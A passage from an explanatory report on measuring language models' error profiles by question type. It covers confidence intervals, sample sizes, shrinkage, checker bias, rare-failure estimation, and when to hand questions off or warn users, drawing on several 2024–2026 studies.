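An agent can also learn from the outcomes of whole tasks. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small Qwen model to state, at every step, its chance of eventual success. The reward for each stated confidence *c*, from 0 to 1, was 1 − (*c* − *Y*)², where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time gets the highest average reward by stating 30%.

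In an experiment by Hathidara, an agent learned from recordings of its earlier attempts at household tasks, text adventures and online shopping. The AUROC of its confidence rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the agent's output scored 0.79 on household tasks, 0.86 on text adventures and 0.80 on shopping. It matched or beat the agent's confidence on the first two, but not on shopping. Long attempts tend to fail, and noticing that an attempt is long requires little self-knowledge. After Hathidara removed what those two features explained, the trained agent's confidence still contained a signal that the untrained agent's lacked.

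A second experiment trained the agent on live household tasks. Its calibration error fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, depending on the form of the reward. Much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeded. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent could have almost eliminated its calibration error by reporting 5.7% confidence at every step, without being able to tell one task from another.

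The agent did get better at separating successes from failures early on, when the number of steps taken is a weak predictor of the outcome. On the first three steps, its AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The 10% of early steps with the highest confidence led to success 56% to 66% of the time, up from 49%.

Hathidara compared attempts at different tasks with repeated attempts at the same task to find out what the agent had learned. The trained agent recognised from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it got no better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In live text adventures, it did improve at this during the first few steps, though the advantage disappeared over the full attempt.

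For an error profile, recognising hard tasks is the more useful skill, because a profile describes tasks rather than attempts. But the new tasks came from the same environment as the training tasks, so the result doesn't show that an agent trained on household chores could predict which shopping tasks it will fail. The study also doesn't compare results with those of other agents, so the hard tasks could be hard for all of them.

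### Types the record leaves out

Kim and Moon's trained models predicted their overall level on new types but did not rank the types correctly. On a new dataset, Xiao and colleagues' predictor could rank answers but misjudged the overall level. The results are compatible because Xiao and colleagues' predictor could read each question and answer and look for mistakes, while Kim and Moon's models had only a short description and two examples, so they could use little besides their average. The models that learned to follow their own consistency also needed to see each question.

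For question types in the record, a program can use the record better than the models did. Kim and Moon combined the success rate in a model's record with the average accuracy of other models on the same type, giving the other models more weight when the record was short. With 15 graded answers per type, this estimate was off by 5.8 points, about half the error of the models given the same record. With two answers per type, it was off by 7.5 points, while the models were off by 20.6.

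Other models' results also give a reasonable estimate for a type that the record leaves out. Suppose GLM-4.6V-Flash's record contained no visual mathematics. On the other ten types, GLM is about 4 points more accurate than the other models. They average 57% on visual mathematics, so a simple estimate for GLM is 61%. Its actual accuracy is 52%, which makes this estimate 9 points too high, whereas GLM's own prediction of 82% was 30 points too high. The 9-point error is due to GLM's particular weakness in visual mathematics, and no method tested so far has reliably predicted that kind of weakness from a model's record on other types.

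## How much data does an error profile need, and how stable is it?

Each error rate in a profile is measured on a limited number of questions, and other questions of the same type would have given a slightly different rate. A *95% interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. In the earlier six-type example, the model got 30 of 60 type E questions wrong, which gives a measured error rate of 50% and a 95% interval from about 38% to 62%. The model made no errors on 40 type F questions, but its true error rate on that type could still be 7%, because a model with that rate would get all 40 right about one time in 18.

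### How many questions per type?

The most common formula for the interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the measured error rate and *n* is the number of questions. For type F, which had no errors in 40 questions, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, but 40 right answers don't prove that the model never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated results. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives 0% to 9% for type F. They also warn that a benchmark with thousands of questions can still give imprecise rates for each type, because it may have only a few dozen questions of each.

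Comparing two types takes more data than measuring one. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Miller recommends working out beforehand whether a test is large enough to detect the difference of interest. For two error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual approximation for the number of questions per type is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size and a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the two types don't differ.

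| Error rates to tell apart | Questions per type | Expected errors in both types together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 | 48 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 60 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 65 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 | 68 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,320 | 70 |

In each row, one type is twice as error-prone as the other. The number of errors needed to detect this difference levels off at around 70 as models improve, but a more accurate model has to answer many more questions to make 70 errors. Model-specific weaknesses also take many questions to detect because they tend to be small. In Kim and Moon's study, these weaknesses had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, and telling an error rate of 20% from one of 26.5% takes about 660 questions per type.

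These figures assume that the questions are unrelated. Many benchmarks contain groups of similar questions, such as the same word problem with different names and numbers. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect by testing a small mathematics model on variants of school problems. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, the model's score varied between samples with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When they came from ten templates with ten variants each, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

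The textbook correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions per template and *ρ* is the share of the variation that lies between templates. Qiu's *ρ* was 0.74, so 100 problems in groups of ten give about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. If type E's 60 questions were ten variants each of six templates with the same *ρ*, they would be worth about eight unrelated questions, and the interval around 50% would run from roughly 20% to 80%. The correction is smaller when the questions in a group are less alike. On programming tasks grouped by software project, *ρ* was typically about 0.03, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

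### Why the worst type looks worse than it is

A question type can have the highest measured error rate because the model is bad at it, because the model was unlucky on the questions tested, or both. Bad luck usually contributes. Luck alone made some of the 200 small types in an earlier example look weak. Even with only 20 types and 50 questions each, the worst type would have a measured error rate of 25% on average if the true rate were 15% for every type.

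Economists call this the *winner's curse*, because the winning bid in an auction often comes from the bidder who overestimated most. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that in randomised experiments the bias is largest when samples are small and the leading options are close together. When one option is clearly ahead, correcting for the bias is usually unnecessary and can make the estimate less accurate. In the six-type example, E's measured rate is 20 points above C's, so E is unlikely to rank first by chance. With 40 narrow types of 25 questions each, much of the ranking could be due to chance.

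A standard remedy is *shrinkage*, which moves each measured rate towards the overall rate, moving rates based on fewer questions further. The measured rate gets the weight *σ*²/(*σ*² + *d*), and the overall rate gets the rest. Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the true rates across types, and *d* is the sampling variance of the measured rate, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*.

For type E, *d* is 0.5 × 0.5/60, or 0.0042. If *σ* is 15 points, *σ*² is 0.0225 and the weight is 0.844. The estimate is then 0.844 × 50% + 0.156 × 15%, or 44.5%. If the model had got three of six questions wrong instead of 30 of 60, the measured rate would still be 50%, but its weight would fall to 0.351 and the estimate to 27%. Type F's measured rate of 0% makes *d* zero, which prevents any shrinkage, so *d* is better calculated from the overall rate of 15%. This gives an estimate of about 2%.

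*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) tested a form of shrinkage on four small models and a range of benchmarks. On multiple-choice questions, shrinkage lowered the average squared error by 30% and narrowed the intervals by 20%, compared with using the measured rates alone. The gain was largest for topics with few questions. Shrinkage made the estimates slightly worse on one set of written-answer tasks, where the measured rates were already precise.

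How much shrinkage helps depends heavily on what the rates are shrunk towards. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task from about 27 graded questions per type. The measured rates had a typical error of 8.2 points, and shrinking them towards a single overall rate barely helped. The error fell to 5.9 points when the researchers also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly and shared information between related types. Kim and Moon used the same idea when they combined a model's record with other models' averages, as described in the previous section.

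Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it can hide a real weakness in a type with few questions by pulling that type's estimated error rate towards the average. A user who flags types with estimated error rates above 30% would miss the type with three errors in six questions, however high its true rate. The only way to find out whether that type is a real weakness is to test more questions of the same type.

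### The Metacognitive Profile Atlas

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) shows how unreliable a single model's profile can be, even with 1,500 questions. It covers 33 models and 250 MMLU questions from each of six domains. For each question, the model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. The profile uses AUROC to measure how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in each domain, not how often the model is wrong.

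The difference matters because the two kinds of profile can give opposite results for the same domain. Confidence was most informative on applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine, with an average AUROC of 0.750, but average accuracy was also lowest there, at 82.8%. An error profile would rank this domain as the weakest, although a user could rely on stated confidence more there than in any other domain.

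When results are averaged over all 33 models, the top and bottom of the domain ranking are reliable. Cacioli redrew the questions at random 500 times, and the applied domain came first every time. Formal reasoning (0.655) was in the bottom two in 93% of the draws and natural science (0.662) in 92%. The order of the middle domains is uncertain, and the applied domain's lead over factual recall was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

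The profiles of individual models are not reliable. Cacioli split the questions into random halves, calculated each model's profile on both, and correlated the two. The median correlation was only 0.16. Overall AUROC was much more stable, correlating at 0.87 between halves across the models. The likely cause is too few errors. Claude Opus 4.6 got 95.1% of the questions right, which leaves about 73 errors across six domains, an average of about 12 in each.

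This unreliability also limits any test of self-knowledge. A split-half correlation of 0.16 corresponds to a reliability of about 0.27 for the full set of questions. By a standard result in test theory, even a perfect prediction of the true profile would correlate with the measured one at only about 0.52 (the square root of 0.27). A researcher who found a correlation of 0.3 couldn't tell whether the model knew little about itself or the measurement was poor.

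Some individual differences between subject areas look too large to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro's AUROC was 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 on natural science, and the two 95% intervals are far apart. However, Gemini had the widest spread of the 33 models, so the winner's curse applies here too.

The six domains also do not form coherent groups. If they did, a model whose confidence was unusually informative in one science subject would tend to have informative confidence in other science subjects. But the correlation between subjects was 0.173 both within and across domains. A model's result for "natural science" therefore does little to predict its result in a science subject that the test left out.

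Results from one way of asking did not predict results from another. Twenty of the models had also taken a test in which they chose to keep or withdraw each answer, and their AUROCs on the two tests had a rank correlation of 0.00. DeepSeek-R1, for example, withdrew 95% of its correct answers on the keep-or-withdraw test, but its stated confidence on MMLU separated right answers from wrong ones quite well, with an AUROC of 0.769. The tests also used different questions, so the difference in format may not fully explain the mismatch.

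### A profile produced by a parser

The first version of the Atlas contained a finding about OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B that turned out to be false. The model's confidence seemed to vary widely but hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.530. Cacioli described this as a distinct kind of failure. He also noted that the much smaller GPT-oss-20B did better, and concluded that how a model is trained matters more than its size.

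The cause was the parser, the program that extracted the answers and confidences from the models' replies. When it found no confidence, it filled in 50, as it did for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 replies. The model was right about 90% of the time whether or not it had stated a confidence, so the filled-in values did not help separate right answers from wrong ones, and they obscured how well its stated confidences did. On the 518 usable replies that remained, the AUROC was 0.800.

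Cacioli found the mistake by rerunning the analysis from the raw replies and withdrew both claims. Even the corrected data can't support a profile of this model by domain, because only 65 to 102 questions remain in each domain and the interval for formal reasoning runs from 0.128 to 0.918.

Ordinary error profiles can have the same problem. The first version of the Atlas also scored 13 unreadable answers as wrong, too few to matter in that case. But suppose a model often hits a length limit during its longest calculations, before it states an answer. A parser that marks these replies as wrong would make the model look weak at calculation, when a higher limit might fix the problem.

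### When the record misses errors

Larger samples reduce the effect of chance, but they don't correct the distortion described earlier, in which more errors go unrecorded on some types than on others. Suppose a model has a true error rate of 20% on two types, each with 1,000 questions, and a checker catches 90% of the errors on the first type and 30% on the second. The record will show error rates of about 18% and 6%. The 95% interval for the second type would run from about 5% to 8%, well below the true rate. Testing 10,000 questions would narrow the interval but not move it toward 20%.

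A formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening can correct this. It subtracts the *false alarm rate*, the share of correct answers the checker marks as wrong, from the recorded error rate. It then divides the result by the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. If the checker in the example has no false alarms, the formula gives 18%/0.9 and 6%/0.3, both 20%.

The correction has to use an accurate catch rate for each type. The checker in the example catches 60% of all errors, but applying that figure to both types would give error rates of 30% and 10%, so the false threefold gap would remain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem in comparisons between models. If a language model judges one model's answers more accurately than another's, applying the same correction to both can reverse which model looks better.

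To find the catch rate, people have to check a sample of the answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that recognises 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones. When this judge marked 30% of answers as correct, narrowing the 95% interval to 10 points took about 200 human-checked answers, however many answers the judge had graded. An error profile would need a sample like this for every type of question.

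Automatic checks can catch very few errors, and their catch rates can differ by type of error. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, reviewed their own company's agent, which takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. People read the conversations and compared their findings with those of the automatic quality check. The check had caught two of nine recurring problems in one batch, and none of 23 confirmed defects in a batch of 100 conversations. The researchers judged it better at catching faults visible in a single reply, such as a made-up statistic, than faults that depended on earlier turns, such as a wrong item in the cart.

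The numbers are small. The check missed problems partly because it failed a conversation only for technical faults, such as a missing reply, and ignored the scores from a language model that often noticed the problems. The scoring scheme also had no category for mistakes with carts or order confirmations. Of 114 notes that described such mistakes, 113 came with a low score for "brand voice". An error profile built from those scores would have listed tone as the agent's main weakness, when the real trouble was with taking orders. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct for a check that catches nothing, because zero recorded errors could then match any true error rate.

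Which answers are graded can also bias a record. Companies often review conversations after a complaint, and these contain more failures than usual. Kawano and colleagues simulated this using users' ratings of chatbot replies, sampling rejected replies about twice as often as others. Their estimates stayed biased as the sample grew. Grading a random sample of each question type avoids this bias.

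### Changes in the model, the questions and the types

An error profile describes one version of a model. In Cacioli's data, Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7 answered the same 1,499 questions. Opus 4.1 made 86 errors and Opus 4.7 made 80, but 31 of those 80 were new, on questions that Opus 4.1 had answered correctly. Between Gemma 3 27B and its successor, Gemma 4 31B, errors fell from 322 to 89, and 32 of the 89 were new. Gemma 4's average stated confidence on those new errors was 91, so its confidence did not help identify them.

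The same model can answer a question differently when it is run again. When Cacioli reran GLM-5 after three months, 1.5% of its answers switched between right and wrong, compared with 4.5% between the two versions of Opus. Most of the difference between the Opus versions therefore probably reflects real changes. But these are changes on individual questions, and the new errors could be of the same types as the old ones. The 80 errors in total are too few to tell.

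The mix of questions can change while the model stays the same. In the six-type example, type A makes up 40% of the questions and type E 6%. If those shares swapped, the overall error rate would rise from 15% to 28.6% and E's lift would fall from 3.3 to 1.7, even though the error rate for each type would be unchanged. A user can correct for this by keeping the rate for each type and recalculating the overall rate with the new shares.

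A change in the mix of questions within a type is harder to notice. As mentioned earlier, GPT-4o made up 6% of its references on major depression and at least 28% on less familiar conditions. If requests were split evenly between the two, a row for mental health citations would show an error rate of 17%. If nine in ten requests concerned depression, the rate would be 8%, and the profile would not show why it had dropped.

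Profiles also depend on how the types are defined. Merging type C (30% wrong) with type D (10%) gives a type with an error rate of 22%, so a user who flags everything above 25% would stop flagging type C questions. When a language model sorts the questions, a new version of the model or a reworded instruction can unintentionally move the boundaries between types. A developer who wants to compare profiles over time therefore needs to keep the old questions and re-sort them under the new definitions.

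### Very rare failures

For some uses, an error rate of 1% is far too high, and the important question is whether a model fails once in a thousand times or once in a hundred thousand. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10 million questions. ("Five nines" refers to 99.999% accuracy.)

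To find a method that used fewer resources, the researchers took nine templates for school mathematics problems and varied the names and numbers to produce about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered each version repeatedly, and the researchers scored each model's majority answer. The failures were highly concentrated in versions with particular numbers. In one problem about juggling balls, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's failures occurred when the ratio had a 1 for the cups of water, which often led the model to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily.

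Their method uses this concentration in three steps:

1. It tests random versions of a problem and records which values appear in the failures.
2. It tests more versions with those values, updates the record, and repeats this for ten rounds.
3. It estimates the failure rate from the deliberately unbalanced sample by giving each failure a smaller weight if its version was over-represented. A failure on a version sampled ten times as often as normal counts as a tenth of a failure.

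This technique, called *importance sampling*, cut the number of tests by a factor of 156 in the best case, but in the 16 other combinations of model and template at the same settings, the saving ranged from none to a factor of 17. It was smallest where failures were common and spread over many values. The researchers simulated these savings by drawing samples from 16 to 40 stored answers per version instead of making new calls to the models.

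The more precise estimates showed differences between models that would have scored the same on ordinary tests. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed 254 times per million and Qwen 614 times, although both were more than 99.9% accurate. When a model never failed, Kim and colleagues could conclude only that its failure rate was probably below about 5 per million.

The juggling problem also shows how narrow a weak type can be. "Word problems with fractions" would look almost error-free in an error profile, and the weakness would show up only in a row for the fraction 2/7. The researchers could find this weakness because they controlled every value in the template and a program could check every answer. Nobody can list all the possible values in a legal question or a request for medical advice, so this method can't yet measure rare failures in those areas.

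## Does flagging weak question types improve decisions?

An error profile can help decide which types of question the model should answer and which it should hand off to a person, a tool or another model. The best choice depends on the error rates, how much harm errors cause, and how much time or money hand-offs take.

### When handing off pays

Suppose a model has an error rate *e* on some type of question, and each error causes a loss *L*. Handing off a question causes a loss *H*, assuming the recipient always answers correctly. If the model answers, the average loss per question is *eL*, so handing off is better when *eL* > *H*, which means the error rate is above *H*/*L*. This trade-off is much older than language models, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) credits Chow with formalising it.

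The table applies the rule to the earlier six-type example, in which the model gets 150 of 1,000 questions wrong. Handing off a question costs $2.

| Cost of an error | Hand off above this error rate | Types handed off | Total cost if the model answers everything | Total cost with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 67% | None | $450 | $450 |
| $5 | 40% | E | $750 | $720 |
| $10 | 20% | C and E | $1,500 | $1,170 |
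| $25 | 8% | All except F | $3,750 | $1,920 |

When an error costs $10, the rule flags types C and E. This catches 75 of the 150 errors, but the recipient also has to deal with 135 questions the model would have answered correctly. The other 75 errors remain among the 790 unflagged questions, an error rate of 9.5%. When an error costs $5, it is less certain whether to flag E, because the 95% interval for its error rate, 38% to 62%, includes the 40% threshold.

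If the recipient also makes mistakes, with an error rate *r* on the same type, handing off is worthwhile only when (*e* − *r*)*L* > *H*. Suppose an error costs $10 and the recipient gets 5% of type C and 40% of type E wrong. Handing off C avoids $2.50 of errors per question, more than the $2 handoff cost. Handing off E avoids only $1, so the model should keep E, even though E is its weakest type.

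This matters most when the recipient is another model, which may find the same types hard. Low confidence can show where the first model is weak, but not whether the recipient would do better. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports two cases in which a small model handed its least confident 10% of answers to Gemma 4 31B-it. In one, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.9%, so Gemma did about 11 points worse on those questions than the small model would have. In the other, accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 80.0%.

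### Adding confidence in single answers

Flagging by type sends many correct answers for review because it treats all questions of a type alike. The model's confidence in each answer can help separate the correct answers from the wrong ones. In the example, suppose the model is confident in 20 of its type E answers and unsure of the other 40, and that two of the 20 and 28 of the 40 are wrong. The confident group's error rate is 10%, below the 20% threshold, so the model should keep those answers and hand off only the other 40. Suppose also that the 50 least confident answers on type A contain 25 of that type's 40 errors. Those 50 answers are worth handing off, though type A as a whole is not. These two changes lower the total cost from $1,170 to $1,000.

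The usual rule for single answers, as in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), is to let the model answer when its calibrated confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise pass the question to a person. But the same stated confidence can correspond to different accuracy on different types of question. If a model's stated confidence is 80% on both type A and type E, but it is right 90% of the time on A and 50% on E, a single threshold will let it answer both types or neither.

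Many methods of recalibrating confidence can't fix this. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that they apply the same increasing function to every score, which leaves the order of the answers unchanged. The same answers would still be handed off first. Calibrating each question type separately can change the order, because an 80% score can become 90% for type A and 50% for type E.

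In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Navya (2026) show how much a separate threshold for each type can matter. They used a simple text classifier, not a language model, to sort news articles in 16 languages by topic. The system was supposed to mislabel at most 10% of all articles and pass doubtful ones to a person. Language is comparable to question type here because a program can usually identify it before classifying the article.

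With one threshold for all languages, the system met its target on average but not for Somali. It handed off only 9.5% of Somali articles to people, and 79.5% of its labels for the rest were correct, so about 19% of all Somali articles got a wrong label. With a threshold set on Somali articles alone, 94.4% of its labels were correct and only about 3% of all Somali articles got a wrong label, but it handed off 42.9% of the articles. A less strict threshold could probably have met the target while handing off fewer articles.

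Separate thresholds raised the share of news articles handed off across all languages from 6.6% to 10.1%. On a second task, judging the sentiment of tweets, the share fell from 59.4% to 58.4%, as people's checking shifted towards the languages that needed it more. Vangala and Navya found that 100 to 200 graded examples per language were enough, provided they resembled the texts the system would process in use.

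The next step is to look for differences within a type. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) estimates the chance that answers by Qwen3-8B are correct. It uses *multicalibration*, which aims to make confidence match accuracy within each of several groups, even if the groups overlap. The procedure repeatedly finds the group and confidence level where confidence is furthest from accuracy, giving more weight to larger sets of answers, and replaces the confidence there with the actual accuracy. It stops when the remaining gaps are small.

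Some groups were question types, defined by topic. Others were based on the reasoning the model wrote before its answer, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or retracted an earlier claim. Another language model sorted the reasoning into these groups. The table shows the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better.

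| Calibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| All answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By features of the reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Calibrating by topic helped on all four sets of questions. Adding features of the reasoning improved the score further, lowering it by another 4.5% to 15%. On three of the sets, the reasoning features alone did almost as well as both together. On the fourth, PopQA, the topic was more useful than the reasoning features.

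Calibrating confidence by topic can hide differences in accuracy within a topic. For example, among computer security answers with a calibrated confidence of 70% to 80%, 74.7% were correct, so the confidence looked accurate. But where the model had considered several plausible answers, only 50% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the others. Judging from the percentages, there were about 34 answers in the first group and 53 in the second, so the exact gap is uncertain. A system also can't use the number of plausible answers considered until the model has finished reasoning, while it can flag a question by type before the model starts.

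### Handing off by the model's own predictions

The calculations so far use measured error rates. Kim and Moon tested whether models' own predictions could replace them. They took 50 questions from each of the 11 scored types of visual question and handed off whole types in order, starting with the type with the lowest predicted accuracy. Each handed-off question counted as correct. They averaged the accuracy over every possible number of hand-offs and scaled the result so that a random order scores 0, ordering the types by the model's actual accuracy, lowest first, scores 1, and the reverse of that order scores −1.

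The 26 open models scored 0.02 on average, about the same as handing off question types at random. Their scores ranged from −0.81 to 0.94, so following some models' predictions would have been much worse than choosing at random. Ordering the types by other models' average accuracy scored 0.84, and only one model's own predictions reached that score.

Kim and Moon trained three models to predict their own accuracy, and the training improved the predictions. The table shows the models' scores on question types left out of the training.

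| Basis for the order | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-31B | GLM-4.6V-Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own predictions before training | 0.62 | 0.16 | −0.48 | 0.10 |
| Own predictions after training on own results | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Own predictions after training on another model's results | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Other models' average accuracy | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Most of the rise from 0.10 to 0.59 comes from GLM, whose ranking had been nearly backwards for its weakest types. Gemma gained far more from another model's results than from its own, so the improvement is not good evidence of self-knowledge. The score's apparent advantage over the 48% to 68% of pairs these models ranked correctly after training is hard to interpret, because in that test they chose directly between narrower types. For all three models, other models' results would still have been the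 better guide.

The answer probability was the best source of information about model-specific weaknesses, but it didn't help much in deciding what to hand off. Ordering the question types by it scored 0.11 with five questions per type and 0.22 with all the questions. Handing off depends on the whole ranking of types by difficulty, and most of that ranking is shared between models. A weak signal about the model-specific part can't make up for getting the shared part wrong.

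This test measures only how the model ranks question types. A second test is closer to the decision rule, because the model answers a type only if its predicted accuracy on that type reaches a fixed threshold. (Handing off above an error rate of 20% is the same as answering when accuracy is at least 80%.) Answering everything scores 0, and deciding by the model's actual accuracy scores 1. Training barely helped. Averaged over thresholds from 50% to 90%, the three models scored 0.00, 0.08 and 0.32 before training and 0.10, 0.10 and 0.25 after it.

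In this test, other models' average accuracy scored 0.92 as a guide for GLM, but 0.10 for Qwen and −0.20 for Gemma, which would have done better answering every question. This is probably because Gemma is about 11 points more accurate than the typical open model, so the average marks question types that Gemma handles well as too risky. Anyone who uses other models' results to decide *whether* to hand off questions, and not just in what order, should first adjust those results for the model's own overall accuracy.

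Kim and Moon also tested a decision about cost. A model could save money by asking for a smaller or more compressed image, as long as its predicted loss of accuracy stayed within the user's limit. The open models' choices were on average 1.6 steps of image quality away from the best one, compared with 0.8 steps for choices based on other models' average losses. For the three trained models, the distance fell from 1.7 steps to 1.0 after they learned from their own losses, and to 1.2 after they learned from another model's. Choices based on other models' average losses were 0.7 steps away.

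### Does a model act on its scores?

A model that has an accurate profile may still not use it. In *MIRROR*, the benchmark described earlier, Wang gave 16 models tasks with two parts, each from a different area such as arithmetic or spatial reasoning. An area counted as weak for a model if its accuracy there, in an earlier test, was below its own median. The models worked under four conditions:

1. They received no information about their accuracy.
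2. They saw their own scores from the earlier test.
3. They saw the scores and instructions to act on them.
4. An external program used the scores to decide which parts the model had to hand off.

Wang's main measure is the *confident failure rate*, the share of parts in weak areas that a model answered itself and got wrong. The rate was 0.600 with no information and 0.605 with scores, a difference chance could easily explain. Instructions lowered it to 0.514 and the external program to 0.143. Wang concludes that models have partial knowledge of their weaknesses but fail to act on it, and that developers should enforce limits from outside the model.

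The large drop in the last condition is weak evidence by itself, because an area that the model hands off can never count as a failure. A program that blocked every "weak" area would score zero even if it had chosen those areas at random. Wang's comparison with other methods has the same problem. Its measure counts errors only in the areas that the weak-area method blocks completely, so that method was certain to score 0%. Handing off the same number of questions, chosen for low confidence, left the measure at about 32%.

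A fairer test is whether models kept the parts they were more likely to get right. Wang reports the necessary figures for 11 models. The last column below divides the second figure by the first.

| Condition | Parts the model answered itself | Parts it answered correctly, out of all parts | Accuracy on the parts it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 89.8% | 32.4% | 36% |
| Scores shown | 84.7% | 31.0% | 37% |
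| Scores and instructions | 76.5% | 28.8% | 38% |
| External program | 45.7% | 21.0% | 46% |

With instructions, the models answered fewer parts but were hardly more accurate on the ones they answered. Like the models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, they became more cautious without getting much better at choosing which parts to answer. The external program chose better, raising accuracy by 10 points, so the measured profile contained useful information. But with the program, the models answered about 11 fewer parts correctly out of every 100, and someone else had to get those right.

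Whether the whole system improved depends on how often the person or tool receiving a handed-off part gets it right. If recipients never made a mistake, the share of parts with a correct result would rise from 42.6% to 75.3%. But in the 540 handed-off parts Wang examined, recipients were right only 50.2% of the time. In a separate calculation with recipients that unreliable, the share rose from 37%, when the model answered everything, to 47%.

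That gain required handing about 50 of every 100 parts to the recipient, which produced about ten more correct results, or one for every five hand-offs. By the decision rule, handing off is worthwhile at this rate only if an error costs at least five times as much as a hand-off. If the recipient were right 80% of the time, each extra correct result would take only two hand-offs. Wang estimates that the program raises costs by only 0.3%, which seems far too low for any use in which people do much of the extra work.

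About 28% of the parts in this experiment had no result because calls to the models failed, which adds some uncertainty. When Wang counted missing results as wrong, the external program reduced confident failures by 56% rather than 73%. That is still a large reduction, but the problem with the measure applies to both figures.

The experiment therefore supports using an external program to make a model's decisions follow its measured error profile, at least where errors have serious consequences. It is weaker evidence that models can identify their weaknesses but fail to act on them, because the program used scores from graded answers rather than the models' own statements.

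### What to tell users

A model that has no one to hand a question to can still warn its user, who then decides whether to check the answer. The warning can cover all of the model's answers, one type of question, or a single answer.

The six-type example shows how much each kind of warning could save a user for whom an error costs $10 and a check costs $2. A general disclaimer, such as "I am wrong 15% of the time", gives no reason to check one answer rather than another. Since 15% is below the 20% error rate at which checking is worth the cost, the user should check nothing, and the errors cost $1,500. Flags on types C and E reduce the total to $1,170. Perfect flags on single answers would mark only the 150 wrong ones and reduce it to $300. No real system comes close to that, but the gap shows how much a user could gain from information about single answers.

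Developers have used both broad and narrow warnings. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. An earlier version included the guideline "Express uncertainty", according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A model could follow that guideline with any of the three kinds of warning. Anthropic's 2024 instruction about made-up citations was more specific, since Claude was to flag one type of question. Fedorova and colleagues propose flagging single answers, with the provider marking each response according to its estimated reliability and perhaps withholding those likely to be unsafe.

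Flags by question type are only as accurate as the error profile behind them. Kim and Moon's results suggest that if a typical open model's flags came from its own predictions, they would mark its weakest types little more often than random flags would. Such flags could also do harm by making users trust the unflagged answers too much. Flags based on graded answers or on other models' results avoid this problem.

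The value of a warning also depends on whether the user can check the answer. Anyone with a calculator can check a flagged sum quickly and reliably, but a user with no legal training who is warned that a model is often wrong about contract law may have no way to tell whether a particular answer is wrong. The warning helps that user only if it prompts them to consult another source, such as a lawyer or the text of the law.

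Users may also stop paying attention to the flags. In the example, 135 of the 210 flagged answers are correct, so a user who checks them all finds nothing wrong almost two times out of three. If the user checks only a random half of the flagged answers, the saving falls from $330 to $165. Adding the error rate to the flag would at least let the user see that half of the type E answers are wrong, compared with less than a third of the type C answers.

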